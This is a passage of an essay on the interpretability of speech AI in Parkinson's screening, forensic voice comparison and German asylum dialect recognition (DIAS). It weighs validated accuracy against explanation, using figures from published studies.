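Even for Whisper, spectral flux only partly explains the detector's decisions. The set of voice measurements that scored 65.9% already included flux and flatness, yet Whisper reached 81.1%. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that Whisper may be better at finding the right moments, or may also use the words. The detector mostly attends to quiet passages, such as pauses, breaths and weak speech, and the flux formula uses the detector's weights A. A doctor could compute the flux herself, but she would need the opaque model to identify which passages to measure.

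The two main features may not be separate either. Flux had a correlation of −0.94 with the prediction and flatness had one of 0.98, so their correlation with each other must be at least as strong as −0.84. The study doesn't report switching either feature off to see whether the prediction changes, so it hasn't shown which of them the detector needs, if either.

### Does one feature have one meaning?

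Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on a much larger scale in *AudioSAE*. They trained them on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each layer's autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 could be active per frame.

If features correspond to real parts of the model, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. The researchers measured the overlap between two features by dividing the number of frames in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. They counted a feature as stable if its overlap with some feature in the other autoencoder was above 0.5. They report that over half of the features are stable, but their detailed results show this only for HuBERT and mainly for its upper layers. On read speech, the share of stable features was 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer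 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. For environmental sounds, it was below half in all five layers.

At most 180 of the 6,144 features (3%) matched between HuBERT and Whisper, so Plantinga and colleagues' findings about Whisper don't automatically apply to HuBERT.

Aparin and colleagues also tried to erase a concept by deleting features. They used recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet, and deleted the features that best distinguished "A" from other vowels. After they deleted about 19% of all features (1,152), a classifier could no longer recognise "A". It could still recognise the other vowels until they had deleted over 27%. The range 19–27% is therefore where "A" was gone and the other vowels were intact, although their summary gives it as the share of features that must be deleted to erase a concept. Erasing a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features.

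These figures also depend on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, deleting 3–6% of the features was enough to erase a vowel. Aparin and colleagues prefer the stricter test without the penalty, because the penalised classifier might miss information that remains. But they had more features than training examples, which made the unpenalised classifier unstable.

The claim that one feature has one meaning might mean that each feature responds to only one kind of sound, which has some support. One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, and others responded to laughter or whispering. Parra, in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, likewise found that a small subset of features in HuBERT consistently matches phonetic events. The claim might also mean that each kind of sound has only one feature, which the deletion experiments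 clearly contradict.

If deleting a single breathiness feature leaves the woman's Parkinson's score unchanged, the detector could still be using her breathiness through hundreds of other features. Aparin and colleagues found no reliable feature for breathing, which is worrying given how heavily the Quebec detector attends to quiet passages.

Changing many features at once is more informative. Whisper sometimes outputs words when there is no speech. Adjusting 100 features linked to this error cut its rate from 37% to 11%, while the share of words Whisper got wrong in real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. With an adjustment three times as strong, it got 98.4% of the words wrong. Those features clearly affect the output as a group, but that is far from enough to give an individual patient a single reason for a decision.

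### Predicting symptoms instead of the disease

Plantinga and colleagues describe another interpretable design, the concept bottleneck, in which a network first predicts concepts that people understand and then bases its decision on them. For Parkinson's, the concepts could be the symptoms that clinicians already rate by ear. The design only works if the developers know all the relevant concepts in advance.

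Engert, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Time vs. Layer*, tested how well wav2vec 2.0 predicts five ratings of dysarthria, rather than building a Parkinson's detector. About 80–90% of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's. They used a version of the model fine-tuned for English speech recognition and kept it frozen. One set of systems averaged over time and learned which layers to emphasise, while another averaged over layers and learned which moments to emphasise. The table shows each set's highest correlation with the clinical ratings.

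| Rating | Choosing layers | Choosing moments |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 0.696 | 0.679 |
| Imprecise consonants | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Inappropriate silences | 0.707 | 0.717 |
| Harsh voice | 0.648 | 0.673 |
| Monoloudness | 0.567 | 0.583 |

Choosing layers gave significantly smaller errors for intelligibility, while choosing moments gave significantly smaller errors for imprecise consonants and harsh voice. This seems reasonable, since intelligibility is judged over a whole utterance. But the differences are small, and simply averaging over both time and layers did nearly as well for most ratings. Layer 12 alone was clearly worse for harsh voice, so a layer that works well for one symptom can work poorly for another.

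If a bottleneck were built on these predictions, a doctor could check the symptom it named by listening again. But with a correlation of 0.583, the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in the monoloudness ratings, so the named symptom would often be wrong.

In *Label-Free Parkinson's Disease Screening from Face and Voice through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Su and Sun (2026) derive named features from HuBERT without clinical ratings. They slowed down healthy people's recordings and measured the average shift in HuBERT's layer-8 vectors, which gives a direction for slow speech. They found a direction for breathy speech the same way, by adding noise that follows the loudness of the voice. A new speaker's score is the sum of how far her vector lies along each direction. A doctor could therefore see whether slowness or breathiness raised the score, although microphone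 hiss might look like breathiness.

The voice detector identified 15 of 20 people with Parkinson's in YouTube videos and wrongly flagged 35 of 137 people without it. It scored a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person 76.5% of the time, but only 60.6% of the time on a smaller set of videos. The method may therefore be less reliable than its main result suggests.

### Rudin's argument and the patients missed

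Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) is the best-known case against opaque models. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also considers it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements. People can find and fix mistakes in a model they understand, which can make it more accurate. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

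The original cross-attention detector supports her point about explanations. Its maps largely reflect which of the patient's measurements were unusually high or low, even though they appear to show what wav2vec 2.0 detected in the speech. RECA-PD comes closer to what she wants, though its four weights still come from an opaque model.

These figures give less support to her claim about accuracy. It holds for sustained vowels, where detectors using named measurements score about two points lower than opaque ones. For sentences the gap is over 13 points, and no interpretable detector described here matches the best opaque ones on connected speech. Her rule therefore wouldn't forbid the opaque detectors. She could reply that researchers haven't tried hard enough, and spectral flux in quiet passages is an obvious candidate for a better measurement. If someone could define those passages without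 Whisper, this measurement could be used directly in an additive model.

Critics of interpretable models reply that lower accuracy means more missed patients. On PC-GITA, the detector using named measurements had an F1 score of 64.1%, compared with 75.7% for the opaque detector. If each detector produces as many false positives as false negatives, the first misses about 36 of every 100 patients and the second about 24, which is a large difference to accept for an interpretable score.

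The tests on unfamiliar datasets make it less likely that the opaque detector's extra accuracy comes from shortcuts, because quirks of one clinic's recordings shouldn't help in another. Age could still contribute in NeuroVoz, where the male patients were about ten years older than the healthy men, but the ages in PC-GITA are well matched.

Neurologists had already diagnosed every patient in the five datasets, on average six to thirteen years earlier, so the patients a detector misses aren't yet missed diagnoses. The Quebec test set is closer to early detection, at 3.1 years after diagnosis, but it includes only 16 patients. These figures don't show how many undiagnosed people either kind of detector would find.

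The argument is also much weaker against RECA-PD than against named measurements alone. RECA-PD's sensitivity was 75.6%, compared with 78.8% for the corrected opaque version. With 50 patients in the dataset, that is a difference of one or two people, and the scores varied by more than nine points between test groups. A clinic choosing between these two would have little reason to prefer the opaque one based on accuracy.

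A detector's errors also include healthy people flagged by mistake. If a clinic screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom had Parkinson's, with the same error rates as Su and Sun's voice detector, it would find 75 patients, miss 25, and flag about 2,500 healthy people. A doctor who knew that a person's score came from breathiness could ask about a cold and repeat the test a few weeks later. With only a score, the doctor would have to refer everyone flagged or guess whom to refer. None of these studies measured whether doctors make better decisions when they know which named feature led to a score, which could matter more than a few points of F1.

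## Voice comparison in court: explanation or tested accuracy

When police have a recording of an anonymous caller, they can ask a forensic laboratory to compare it with a recording of a suspect. Laboratories increasingly use automatic systems that turn each voice into a list of unnamed numbers. The forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison and others argue that a court doesn't need to know what the numbers mean, as long as someone has tested the system under the conditions of the case. Critics reply that a system can do well on average and still fail on some voices. Some engineers have built systems that give reasons for each comparison, but these make more errors than comparable opaque systems, and their reasons don't fully match what determined the result.

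### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

In *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) describe a system they used in a real case. The software finds the speech in a recording and measures the energy in 40 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A neural network turns these measurements into an embedding, one vector of 512 numbers for the whole recording. The network learned from about a million recordings labelled by speaker, so it isn't self-supervised, but its numbers are as hard to interpret as HuBERT's. A further step reduces the 512 numbers to 120, keeping differences between speakers and suppressing those between recording conditions.

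A statistical model compares the two vectors and produces a score. The score depends on how similar the voices are and on how typical they are, since two people with ordinary voices and the same accent can sound alike. The score still has no meaning as evidence, so the last step, calibration, converts it:

log LR = a + b · score

The constants a and b come from pairs of recordings for which the researchers know whether the speaker is the same. LR is the likelihood ratio:

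LR = p(E | same speaker) / p(E | different speakers)

E stands for the observed properties of the two voices. If these properties occur in 2% of same-speaker pairs and 0.02% of different-speaker pairs, the ratio is 100. In a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 100 occurs about 100 times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs.

A ratio of 100 doesn't mean that the suspect is 99% certain to be the caller. That also depends on the other evidence:

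posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose the suspect is the woman who said "I'll call you back tomorrow", and 1,000 other people could equally well have made the anonymous call. The prior odds are 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a ratio of 10,000, the probability would be about 91%.

This is why *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which argues that voices are not unique imprints, recommends that examiners start from two competing propositions. In the second, they have to specify who else might have been speaking. If the woman's lawyer argues that her sister made the call, the ratio has to compare her with her sister rather than with women in general.

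### Validating a system for one case

In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), 13 authors set out how to test a voice comparison system. The laboratory runs it on many pairs of recordings, knowing in each case whether the speaker is the same. In each pair, one recording should resemble the anonymous call and the other the suspect's recording, in properties such as length, noise and phone connection. The speakers must come from the relevant population, and none of their speech may have been used to train the system.

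The usual error measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRₛ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR_d) ]

The left-hand sum runs over the Nₛ same-speaker pairs and the right-hand sum over the N_d different-speaker pairs. A same-speaker pair with a ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to its sum, but one with a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.66, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A system that always outputs 1, which is no evidence either way, has a Cllr of exactly 1.

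Morrison and colleagues consider 1 the only logical threshold, because even weak evidence can matter when combined with other evidence. This reasoning is sound if jurors treat weak evidence as weak. Morrison and colleagues also want the expert to check the result against the range of ratios in the validation. If no test pair produced a ratio above 100 and the case produces one of 10,000, something has probably gone wrong.

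Weber and colleagues worked on a case in which women with Australian accents phoned call centres from mobile phones. To imitate these calls, the researchers passed good recordings of other Australian women through simulated mobile, landline and call-centre compression. They used 108 women for calibration and testing, which gave 108 same-speaker and 11,556 different-speaker comparisons. They also ran the test with men. The table shows the Cllr for one of the three kinds of compression.

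| Speech in the questioned recording | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.374 | 0.330 |
| 10 seconds | 0.251 | 0.241 |
| 30 seconds | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| 60 seconds | 0.117 | 0.090 |
| 180 seconds | 0.096 | 0.077 |

The system did better on men than on women in 29 of the 30 combinations of length and compression. Weber and colleagues can't say whether this comes from the training, the larger number of women in the test or the voices themselves. A court doesn't need to know the cause to use the result, as long as the expert reports the figure for women.

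The same software scored 0.208 on a standard test set of men on noisy landline calls, but between 0.057 and 0.118 on the men in the table's test with a similar length of speech. So a single accuracy figure from a brochure would be of little use to a court. The shortest recordings in the table's test had five seconds of speech, so the results don't cover the woman's three-second sentence. They don't cover shouting either, because the laboratory removed passages in which the speakers sounded agitated or raised their voices. Under the consensus, an expert without suitable test data should refuse to make the comparison.

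People still make judgements in this process, but mostly before they know the result. Two practitioners separately marked the speech in the questioned and the known recordings. A third checked both sets, waiting two months between them to avoid comparing the voices by ear. The choice of validation data is also a judgement, and the expert should disclose it to the court.

### Trusting a reliable black box

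Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *The opacity myth*, argue that validation, rather than an understanding of its methods, entitles a court to trust a system. They point out that US evidence law and English practice directions list validation under relevant conditions as a consideration, but not explainability. They also argue that the charge of opacity applies more to an expert who listens to two recordings and declares a match, because nobody can inspect that judgement, while anyone can inspect a program's code and data.

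Their letter responded to a study in which Swofford and Champod interviewed lawyers, judges, laboratory managers and scholars. One question described machine-learning methods as often black boxes even to their developers, and *The opacity myth* calls this premise false. Swofford and Champod defended their study in *Machine learning algorithms in forensic science* (2022).

The premise is false about the algorithms, since their developers can describe every step exactly. It is more accurate about the embeddings. Hughes, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* that nobody knows precisely which phonetic properties these vectors capture. Vincent Hughes also co-wrote the consensus, so this criticism doesn't come from an outsider.

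The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that doctors have long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Aspirin was in use for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to harmful treatments, so London puts more trust in careful testing than in explanations.

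Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) develop this into a general account in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They hold that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process that produces it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, the algorithm's track record and expert knowledge. They add that a reliable output doesn't determine what a doctor ought to do with it.

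An important weakness in the comparison with medicine is that courts rarely learn for certain who made a phone call, whereas doctors usually find out whether a treatment helped. A drug that fails in practice builds up a bad record, but a voice comparison system's history in real cases provides little evidence of its accuracy. Nearly all the evidence has to come from validation, so the choice of test recordings matters more than the equivalent choice would for a drug already in wide use.

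Morrison's position is also stricter than London's about what counts as evidence. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* says that validation under the conditions of the case is the only way to know how well a system performs under them. Phoneticians who compare voices by ear and by acoustic measurement disagree with this. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) denies that there is only one acceptable way to demonstrate validity, and defends testing the competence of the human expert instead. Such tests can also produce error rates, and the phoneticians accept that testing is necessary, so the dispute is mostly about what to test.

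### Voices that the average hides

Hughes and colleagues tested VOCALISE, a system that laboratories around the world use in casework, on mobile phone calls by 48 men and 46 women. The overall Cllr was 0.13 for the men and 0.11 for the women. But about 15% of the speakers had a Cllr above 0.2, and one man had a Cllr over 1.2, which means a court would have been better off without the system for comparisons involving him.

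Harrington, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, looked at the same 48 men more closely. With the best of the four systems, a suitable threshold could separate all the same-speaker comparisons from all the different-speaker ones for 38 of the men. For eight of the other ten, the errors came from just one of the man's three recordings. That recording differed from his other two in ways such as background noise, voice quality or vocal effort, which made him sound unlike himself. In court, such errors would mostly help guilty defendants.

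The remaining two men are more worrying for innocent suspects. For each of them, nearly all the problematic comparisons were with one particular other man, and the likelihood ratios were above 1, wrongly supporting the claim that the two men were the same speaker. These numbers are small, and each man had only a handful of recordings. Still, an innocent suspect couldn't tell from the average that his voice resembles the caller's in this way.

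Morrison's side can reasonably reply that the validation pairs include people who sound alike, which limits how high the calibrated ratio can be. If nobody can tell in advance which voices are difficult, a ratio that averages over easy and difficult ones is the best available statement of the evidence.

The reply works less well when experts can hear the difference. If the anonymous caller spoke with unusual effort, the validation recordings should include speakers doing the same. To choose these recordings, the laboratory has to know which properties of a recording affect the system. Research on what the embeddings encode would therefore improve validation, even if no judge saw the results. Wormald, Foulkes and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of x vectors and automatic speaker recognition scores to vocal variation*, consider the lack of such knowledge an obstacle to using these systems in casework.

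Human experts may also notice things a system misses. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which phoneticians could generally tell apart speakers that an older system had wrongly matched, mainly by voice quality. In their own data, poor system performance wasn't well correlated with pitch or voice quality, and they think these properties could add information for some speakers.

A defendant can challenge a good deal under the consensus because the expert has to disclose the propositions, the relevant population and the validation data. A second expert can then argue that the test speakers had the wrong accent or the test calls were too clean. In the Australian case, the laboratory also had enough recordings of the known speaker to test the system on her own voice. It compared her seven longest recordings with her spare ones and with other women's recordings. Weber and colleagues don't publish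 the results, but a test like this could show whether a suspect has one of the difficult voices, and a defence lawyer could reasonably ask for it.

It is harder to challenge what the system responded to. Suppose the woman says that it matched the recordings by the hum of the fridge in a kitchen she shares with her sister. Validation gives some protection because the same-speaker and different-speaker pairs pass through the same simulated phone lines, so the line can't indicate the right answer, whereas background noise did in the dementia recordings. But if no validation pair shared a hum, the results don't show how a shared hum would affect the system's output. Her expert could add the hum to recordings of other women and check whether their likelihood ratios rise. This experiment would be more useful to her than a general description of the network.

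### Comparing voices phoneme by phoneme

The simplest explanation a system could produce is a heat map over the recording. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) compared two methods for making such maps and found that which worked better depended on the network layer they used. They also note that there is little research on whether these maps are accurate.

Another approach compares attributes that people can name. Wu (2025), in *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, built a system that uses attributes such as accent, nationality and profession to judge whether two recordings are of the same speaker. These attributes are easy to understand, but they are poor evidence of identity because thousands of people share an accent. A defendant could also fairly object to a comparison that counts her nationality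 against her.

Phoneticians usually compare individual sounds, and two systems take a similar approach. *ExPO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a phone recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 to mark where each sound begins and ends. ExPO's network averages its vectors within each sound to produce up to 40 phonetic traits per recording, then combines the traits into one embedding. The final score comes from comparing the embeddings of the two recordings. ExPO also shows how similar the two speakers' traits are. In one pair with a final score of 0.914, for example, the vowel in "come" scored 0.958.

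The system does not base its decision on these similarities, however. When the researchers used the average of the similarities to decide instead, the equal error rate was 6.78%, compared with 1.55% for the real score. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the share of same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected equals the share of different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted. The embeddings must therefore contain useful information that the displayed similarities leave out. Ma and colleagues treat closer agreement between the two scores as better explainability, but two scores can agree even when the reasons behind them differ.

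The same team addressed this problem in *PhiNet* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the phonemes do determine the score:

score = tanh( Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ )

The sums run over the phonemes that occur in both recordings. Each sᵢ is based on the similarity of the two speakers' traits for phoneme i, and wᵢ is a learned weight between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair of recordings. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. In one pair from different speakers, the "f" sounds were similar and the "n" sounds were dissimilar. Because "f" has a weight of only 0.01 and "n" has a weight of 1, the final score was −0.975.

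The weights are a global explanation, and the phoneme scores are a local one that an expert can check by listening. The high weights for "n", "m" and several vowels fit what phoneticians already believed. PhiNet also gives "s" a high weight, but it uses frequencies up to 7,600 hertz. Ordinary phone calls cut off frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the energy of an "s" lies, so PhiNet's weights might need to be quite different for a recorded call.

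The table compares opaque systems with three that explain their decisions, all tested on the same set of celebrity interviews. The last row is CoLMbo-SV, which generates a report on each pair of voices.

| System | Error rate (%) | Opaque comparison | Its error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO | 1.55 | Same basic network without traits | 1.28 |
| PhiNet | 4.19 | Similar network, trained the same way | 2.65 |
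| PhiNet | 4.19 | Published version of that network | 1.22 |
| CoLMbo-SV | 0.99 | Its own speaker encoder | 0.34 |

PhiNet makes over 50% more errors than the network trained the same way, and more than three times as many as the published network. Ma and colleagues call PhiNet's gap reasonable, but it is large enough that Rudin's rule wouldn't require a court to prefer PhiNet.

PhiNet's reasons are also only partly faithful. Ma and colleagues cut each phoneme's sound out of the recordings in one test, and dropped only its trait from the score in another. If a trait contained information only about its own phoneme, both changes should have affected accuracy equally. The trends were similar, but there was a notable gap between the two effects. The researchers suspect that the traits also contain information about neighbouring sounds, much as a frame in HuBERT does. An expert who listened to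 the "n" sounds might therefore be checking the wrong part of the word.

Training on more data made PhiNet more accurate but not more faithful, and the mismatch grew on the two hardest test sets. Ma and colleagues think the network may have learned to make better use of adjacent sounds, which would be a conflict between accuracy and explanation.

### A report that doesn't follow the verdict

*CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, September 2026) instead keeps an opaque speaker encoder, built on the self-supervised model W2V-BERT 2.0, and connects it to a language model. Separate software takes 18 measurements from each recording, including pitch, jitter, formants and background noise, and passes them as text to the language model, which writes a report in the style of a forensic comparison, ending with a verdict.

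The reports are fairly accurate descriptions. About 82% of their numbers match the measurements, though only 0.2% of the reports get every number right, since a typical report contains around 100. The check is lenient, because a number passes if it is within 0.5 or 5% of any measurement from either recording, even if the report attaches it to the wrong voice.

The verdict is slightly less accurate when the numbers are easier to check. A version that received the measurements as learned vectors instead of text had a lower error rate (0.76% rather than 0.99%), but only 69% of its numbers matched.

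Baali and colleagues then tested whether the reports explain the verdicts. For 600 pairs of recordings, they calculated how much the verdict would change if the embeddings moved slightly in the direction of each property. The reports mentioned 52.3% of the three most influential properties for their own pair, and 49.6% of those for a different, randomly chosen pair. The reports therefore discuss much the same properties regardless of which ones influenced the verdict. Telling the language model which properties mattered made no difference.

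The training data are probably the cause of this. Another language model, Gemini, wrote the example reports after being told whether the speakers were the same, so CoLMbo-SV learned from justifications of known answers. The examples contain no information about why an automatic system would have reached those answers.

In the sensitivity test, the verdict responded to the noise level and the proportion of speech in the recordings, as well as to pitch and voice quality. This doesn't show that noise changed any verdict, because the researchers made no direct changes to the recordings. But it is a good reason to test the system on pairs of recordings from different people with the same background noise. The existing tests used read speech and interviews, not phone calls.

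In all these evaluations, the researchers measured the explanations by calculation. They didn't ask phoneticians, lawyers or jurors to use them, so it is unknown whether a phoneme score or a written report helps anyone spot a wrong match. A report could also make jurors overconfident in a match, just as a misleading heat map can make a doctor overconfident.

Baali and colleagues warn against using the system in legal settings unless qualified phoneticians inspect its reports. A phonetician can confirm that the pitch is 146 hertz in both recordings and judge how common that is, but she can't tell from the report whether the pitch affected the system's decision.

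## Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a program called DIAS to check where asylum seekers come from. Applicants without valid papers describe a picture over the phone, and DIAS estimates which dialect they are speaking. DIAS uses older methods rather than a self-supervised speech model. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) lists them as i-vectors, phoneme statistics and syntax analysis. DIAS is still a documented case of a government using opaque speech analysis in decisions about people, and Germany is the only country that currently uses such software for asylum.

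### From a picture description to a percentage

An official can ask an applicant aged 14 or over for a speech sample if the applicant has no valid identity document, or if the official doubts the document or the stated origin. BAMF's internal instruction *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024) rules out the test for people who already have a visa on record, since an embassy will have checked their passports.

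In 2025, 65.4% of applicants had no recognised proof of identity, according to *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2026* (Bünger, Achelwilm and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the Left party. In decisions on the merits, 44.3% of applicants without such proof received protection, compared with 37.5% of all applicants, so lacking it doesn't make a claim weak.

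Applicants usually take the test when they file their application, before the interview about why they fled. *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a BAMF staff tutorial, describes the steps. The official enters the file number, DIAS calls a phone in the office, and the applicant speaks into the receiver for at least two minutes. DIAS checks whether the recording contains enough speech and not too much noise, and the official should repeat the recording if the quality is too low. The test report then goes into the applicant's file.

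A report might show 85% for Gulf Arabic, 10% for Levantine and 5% for Maghrebi. The other categories are Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, Dari, Farsi, and "other". The interviewing official uses the report to prepare questions. *Sprachbiometrie*, an older BAMF instruction, already required officials to tell applicants about any contradiction and let them respond.

An i-vector summarises a recording as a list of numbers, usually several hundred. In the standard version of the method, developers first build a model of speech in general, which consists of many clusters of similar sounds. They then calculate how far the clusters have to move to fit one recording:

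M = m + Tw

Here m contains the average positions of the clusters, M contains their positions for this recording, and w is the i-vector. The matrix T, learned from many recordings, describes the main ways in which recordings differ. Like the 768 numbers in a HuBERT vector, the numbers in w have no names, and they combine the effects of dialect, the speaker's voice and the phone line.

Phoneme statistics are easier to interpret because a linguist can check them by listening. For example, many people in the Gulf say "g" in words where people in Damascus use a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh". DIAS could in principle report such differences, but its reports give only dialects, percentages and details about the recording.

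### How often DIAS is right

The German government publishes recognition rates, which seem to be the share of test recordings that DIAS assigns to the right dialect. Its November 2023 reply to parliament, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, gives the rates for 2017 and 2023. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) gives those for 2022.

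| Year | Arabic dialects | Dari | Pashto | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 80% | not yet in use | not yet in use | Bundesregierung |
| 2022 | about 80% | about 73% | about 77% | Riemer and colleagues |
| 2023 | about 87% | no figure given | use ended in April | Bundesregierung |

More recently, BAMF has given a rate of "up to 85%". It is unclear why this is lower than the 2023 figure.

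BAMF had only added Dari, Farsi and Pashto in July 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman on the plan. He directs the consortium that sells BAMF most of its training data. He called drawing clear lines between the three "probably pretty much hopeless", but stressed that he was no expert on them. His doubt fits Dari and Farsi, both forms of Persian, better than Pashto, a separate language.

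A single rate for Arabic can also hide large differences between dialects. According to Riemer and colleagues, critics found in 2022 that DIAS did badly for countries with many local varieties, such as Yemen and Sudan. Nuremberg's university of applied sciences evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

When members of parliament asked how often DIAS was wrong, the government replied that it had no "error rate" in that sense, because each result is only a hint about someone's origin. This is a poor answer, since officials need to know how often these hints are wrong to decide how much weight to give them.

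Suppose 900 applicants who are telling the truth about where they come from take the test. Assume that they all speak the dialect the office expects from their region, that DIAS is right 85% of the time for every dialect, and that officials treat any result other than the expected dialect as a contradiction. Officials would then see a contradiction in 135 of these truthful cases.

It would also contradict between 85 and 100 of the 100 untruthful applicants, depending on how often its errors matched their false claims. So 57–61% of the people it contradicted would be telling the truth. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants were untruthful, that share would fall to 26–29%.

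Nobody knows what share of claims are false, but the government's figures are consistent with a low one. Officials used DIAS 29,632 times in 2022, and 22% of the reports did not support what the applicant had said. At that year's recognition rates, DIAS would have contradicted roughly 20–27% of applicants even if everyone had told the truth. Bünger and colleagues also report that when BAMF extracted data from 12,556 phones in 2023, the results supported a suspicion of false information in only 28 cases. But many phones may have contained nothing useful.

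In the first half of 2024, officials used DIAS only 2,431 times, and 9% of the reports did not support the applicant. Riemer and colleagues describe the 9% figure as an improvement in accuracy, but it reflects how often DIAS agreed with applicants, not how often it was right. The figure is surprisingly low, since a system with an 87% recognition rate should contradict about 13% of truthful applicants. Perhaps officials count a report as supportive when DIAS ranks the claimed dialect second. They enter these results by hand, and the government warns that the data are of limited reliability.

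The overall recognition rate doesn't show whether the percentages in individual DIAS reports are well calibrated. If they are, about 85 of every 100 results reported with 85% probability should be correct.

### An early hint before the interview

Manzotti summarises the government's case for DIAS in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*. Officials get information about an applicant's origin early, which is supposed to speed up the procedure, reduce fraud and improve security. BAMF introduced the software after a German far-right extremist obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

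BAMF also stresses that a person makes the decision. Under its guidelines, officials may not grant or refuse protection on the basis of DIAS alone and must consider the result alongside all the other evidence. DIAS can also help applicants, because someone who fled without a passport may have little else to support her account. Most reports support the applicant.

Critics question whether nationality can be inferred from speech. Manzotti points out that language analysis can at best show where someone grew up or lived for a long time, while nationality is a legal status. People who live near a border may speak like their neighbours on the other side, and years of living elsewhere can change how someone speaks. BAMF says it uses DIAS only for speakers of supported dialects, but officials often can't know in advance which dialect an applicant speaks, since the test is meant to identify it.

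The official sees the result before hearing the applicant's full story, and Manzotti finds it hard to believe that a contradictory report wouldn't prejudice the interviewer. Verfassungsblog warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over other evidence, and of selective adherence, the tendency to follow the computer's advice mainly when it fits existing beliefs. BAMF doesn't specifically train its staff to deal with either, and it can't say exactly how much weight DIAS carries in final decisions.

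AlgorithmWatch says that DIAS has strongly influenced some cases, but a few cases don't show how common this is or whether officials rely on DIAS too much. BAMF could test how much the reports influence officials by giving them practice files that differ only in the DIAS report and comparing their decisions. If a wrong report made officials much more likely to disbelieve a truthful applicant, the rule that a human decides would offer little protection.

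The benefits are uncertain as well. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) describes the office's digital tools as expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful. The published figures show how often the reports match what applicants say, but not how much time the reports save or how many false claims they uncover.

### Three reasons to give an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to institutions that have power over them, which is hard if they don't know how those institutions make decisions. Explanations can help them decide what to do before a decision and challenge mistakes afterwards. Another argument is that people deserve reasons out of respect, even if the reasons won't change the outcome.

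The argument from mistakes is the easiest to apply to DIAS. A woman from Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria might speak a form of Arabic close to Iraqi, as many people there do. If DIAS gives 70% for Iraqi and 20% for Levantine, an official might suspect that she is from Iraq. DIAS may have classified her speech correctly, in which case the official's mistake is to infer the wrong country from her dialect. A dialect map would be enough to correct this mistake, without anyone having to interpret an i-vector.

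If she came from Damascus and DIAS misclassified her because of a bad phone line, she would need access to the recording and a linguist to listen to it. A map wouldn't help, but a list of the sounds that raised the Iraqi score would show the linguist what to check, as long as it accurately reflected what DIAS had done. It would also help to know how often DIAS confuses Levantine with Iraqi Arabic.

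Applicants can dispute the result in their interview and offer other evidence. But according to Verfassungsblog, they can't find out how DIAS analysed their speech or how much the result affected the decision. BAMF gave short, evasive answers to detailed questions submitted under Germany's freedom of information law, and an applicant with a few weeks to prepare is unlikely to learn more. No court cases about DIAS were pending in June 2026.

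An applicant might not realise that DIAS played a role. A refusal must come with written reasons, and Liontou's *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures* treats this as a reason to pay particular attention to explainability. But under BAMF's 2024 instruction, officials who use a report on phone data should normally cite the interview instead in their written decision. If they treat DIAS reports the same way, a refusal could cite the woman's confused answers without mentioning that a wrong dialect result had prompted the questions. Her lawyer would have to find the report in the file and work out the connection.

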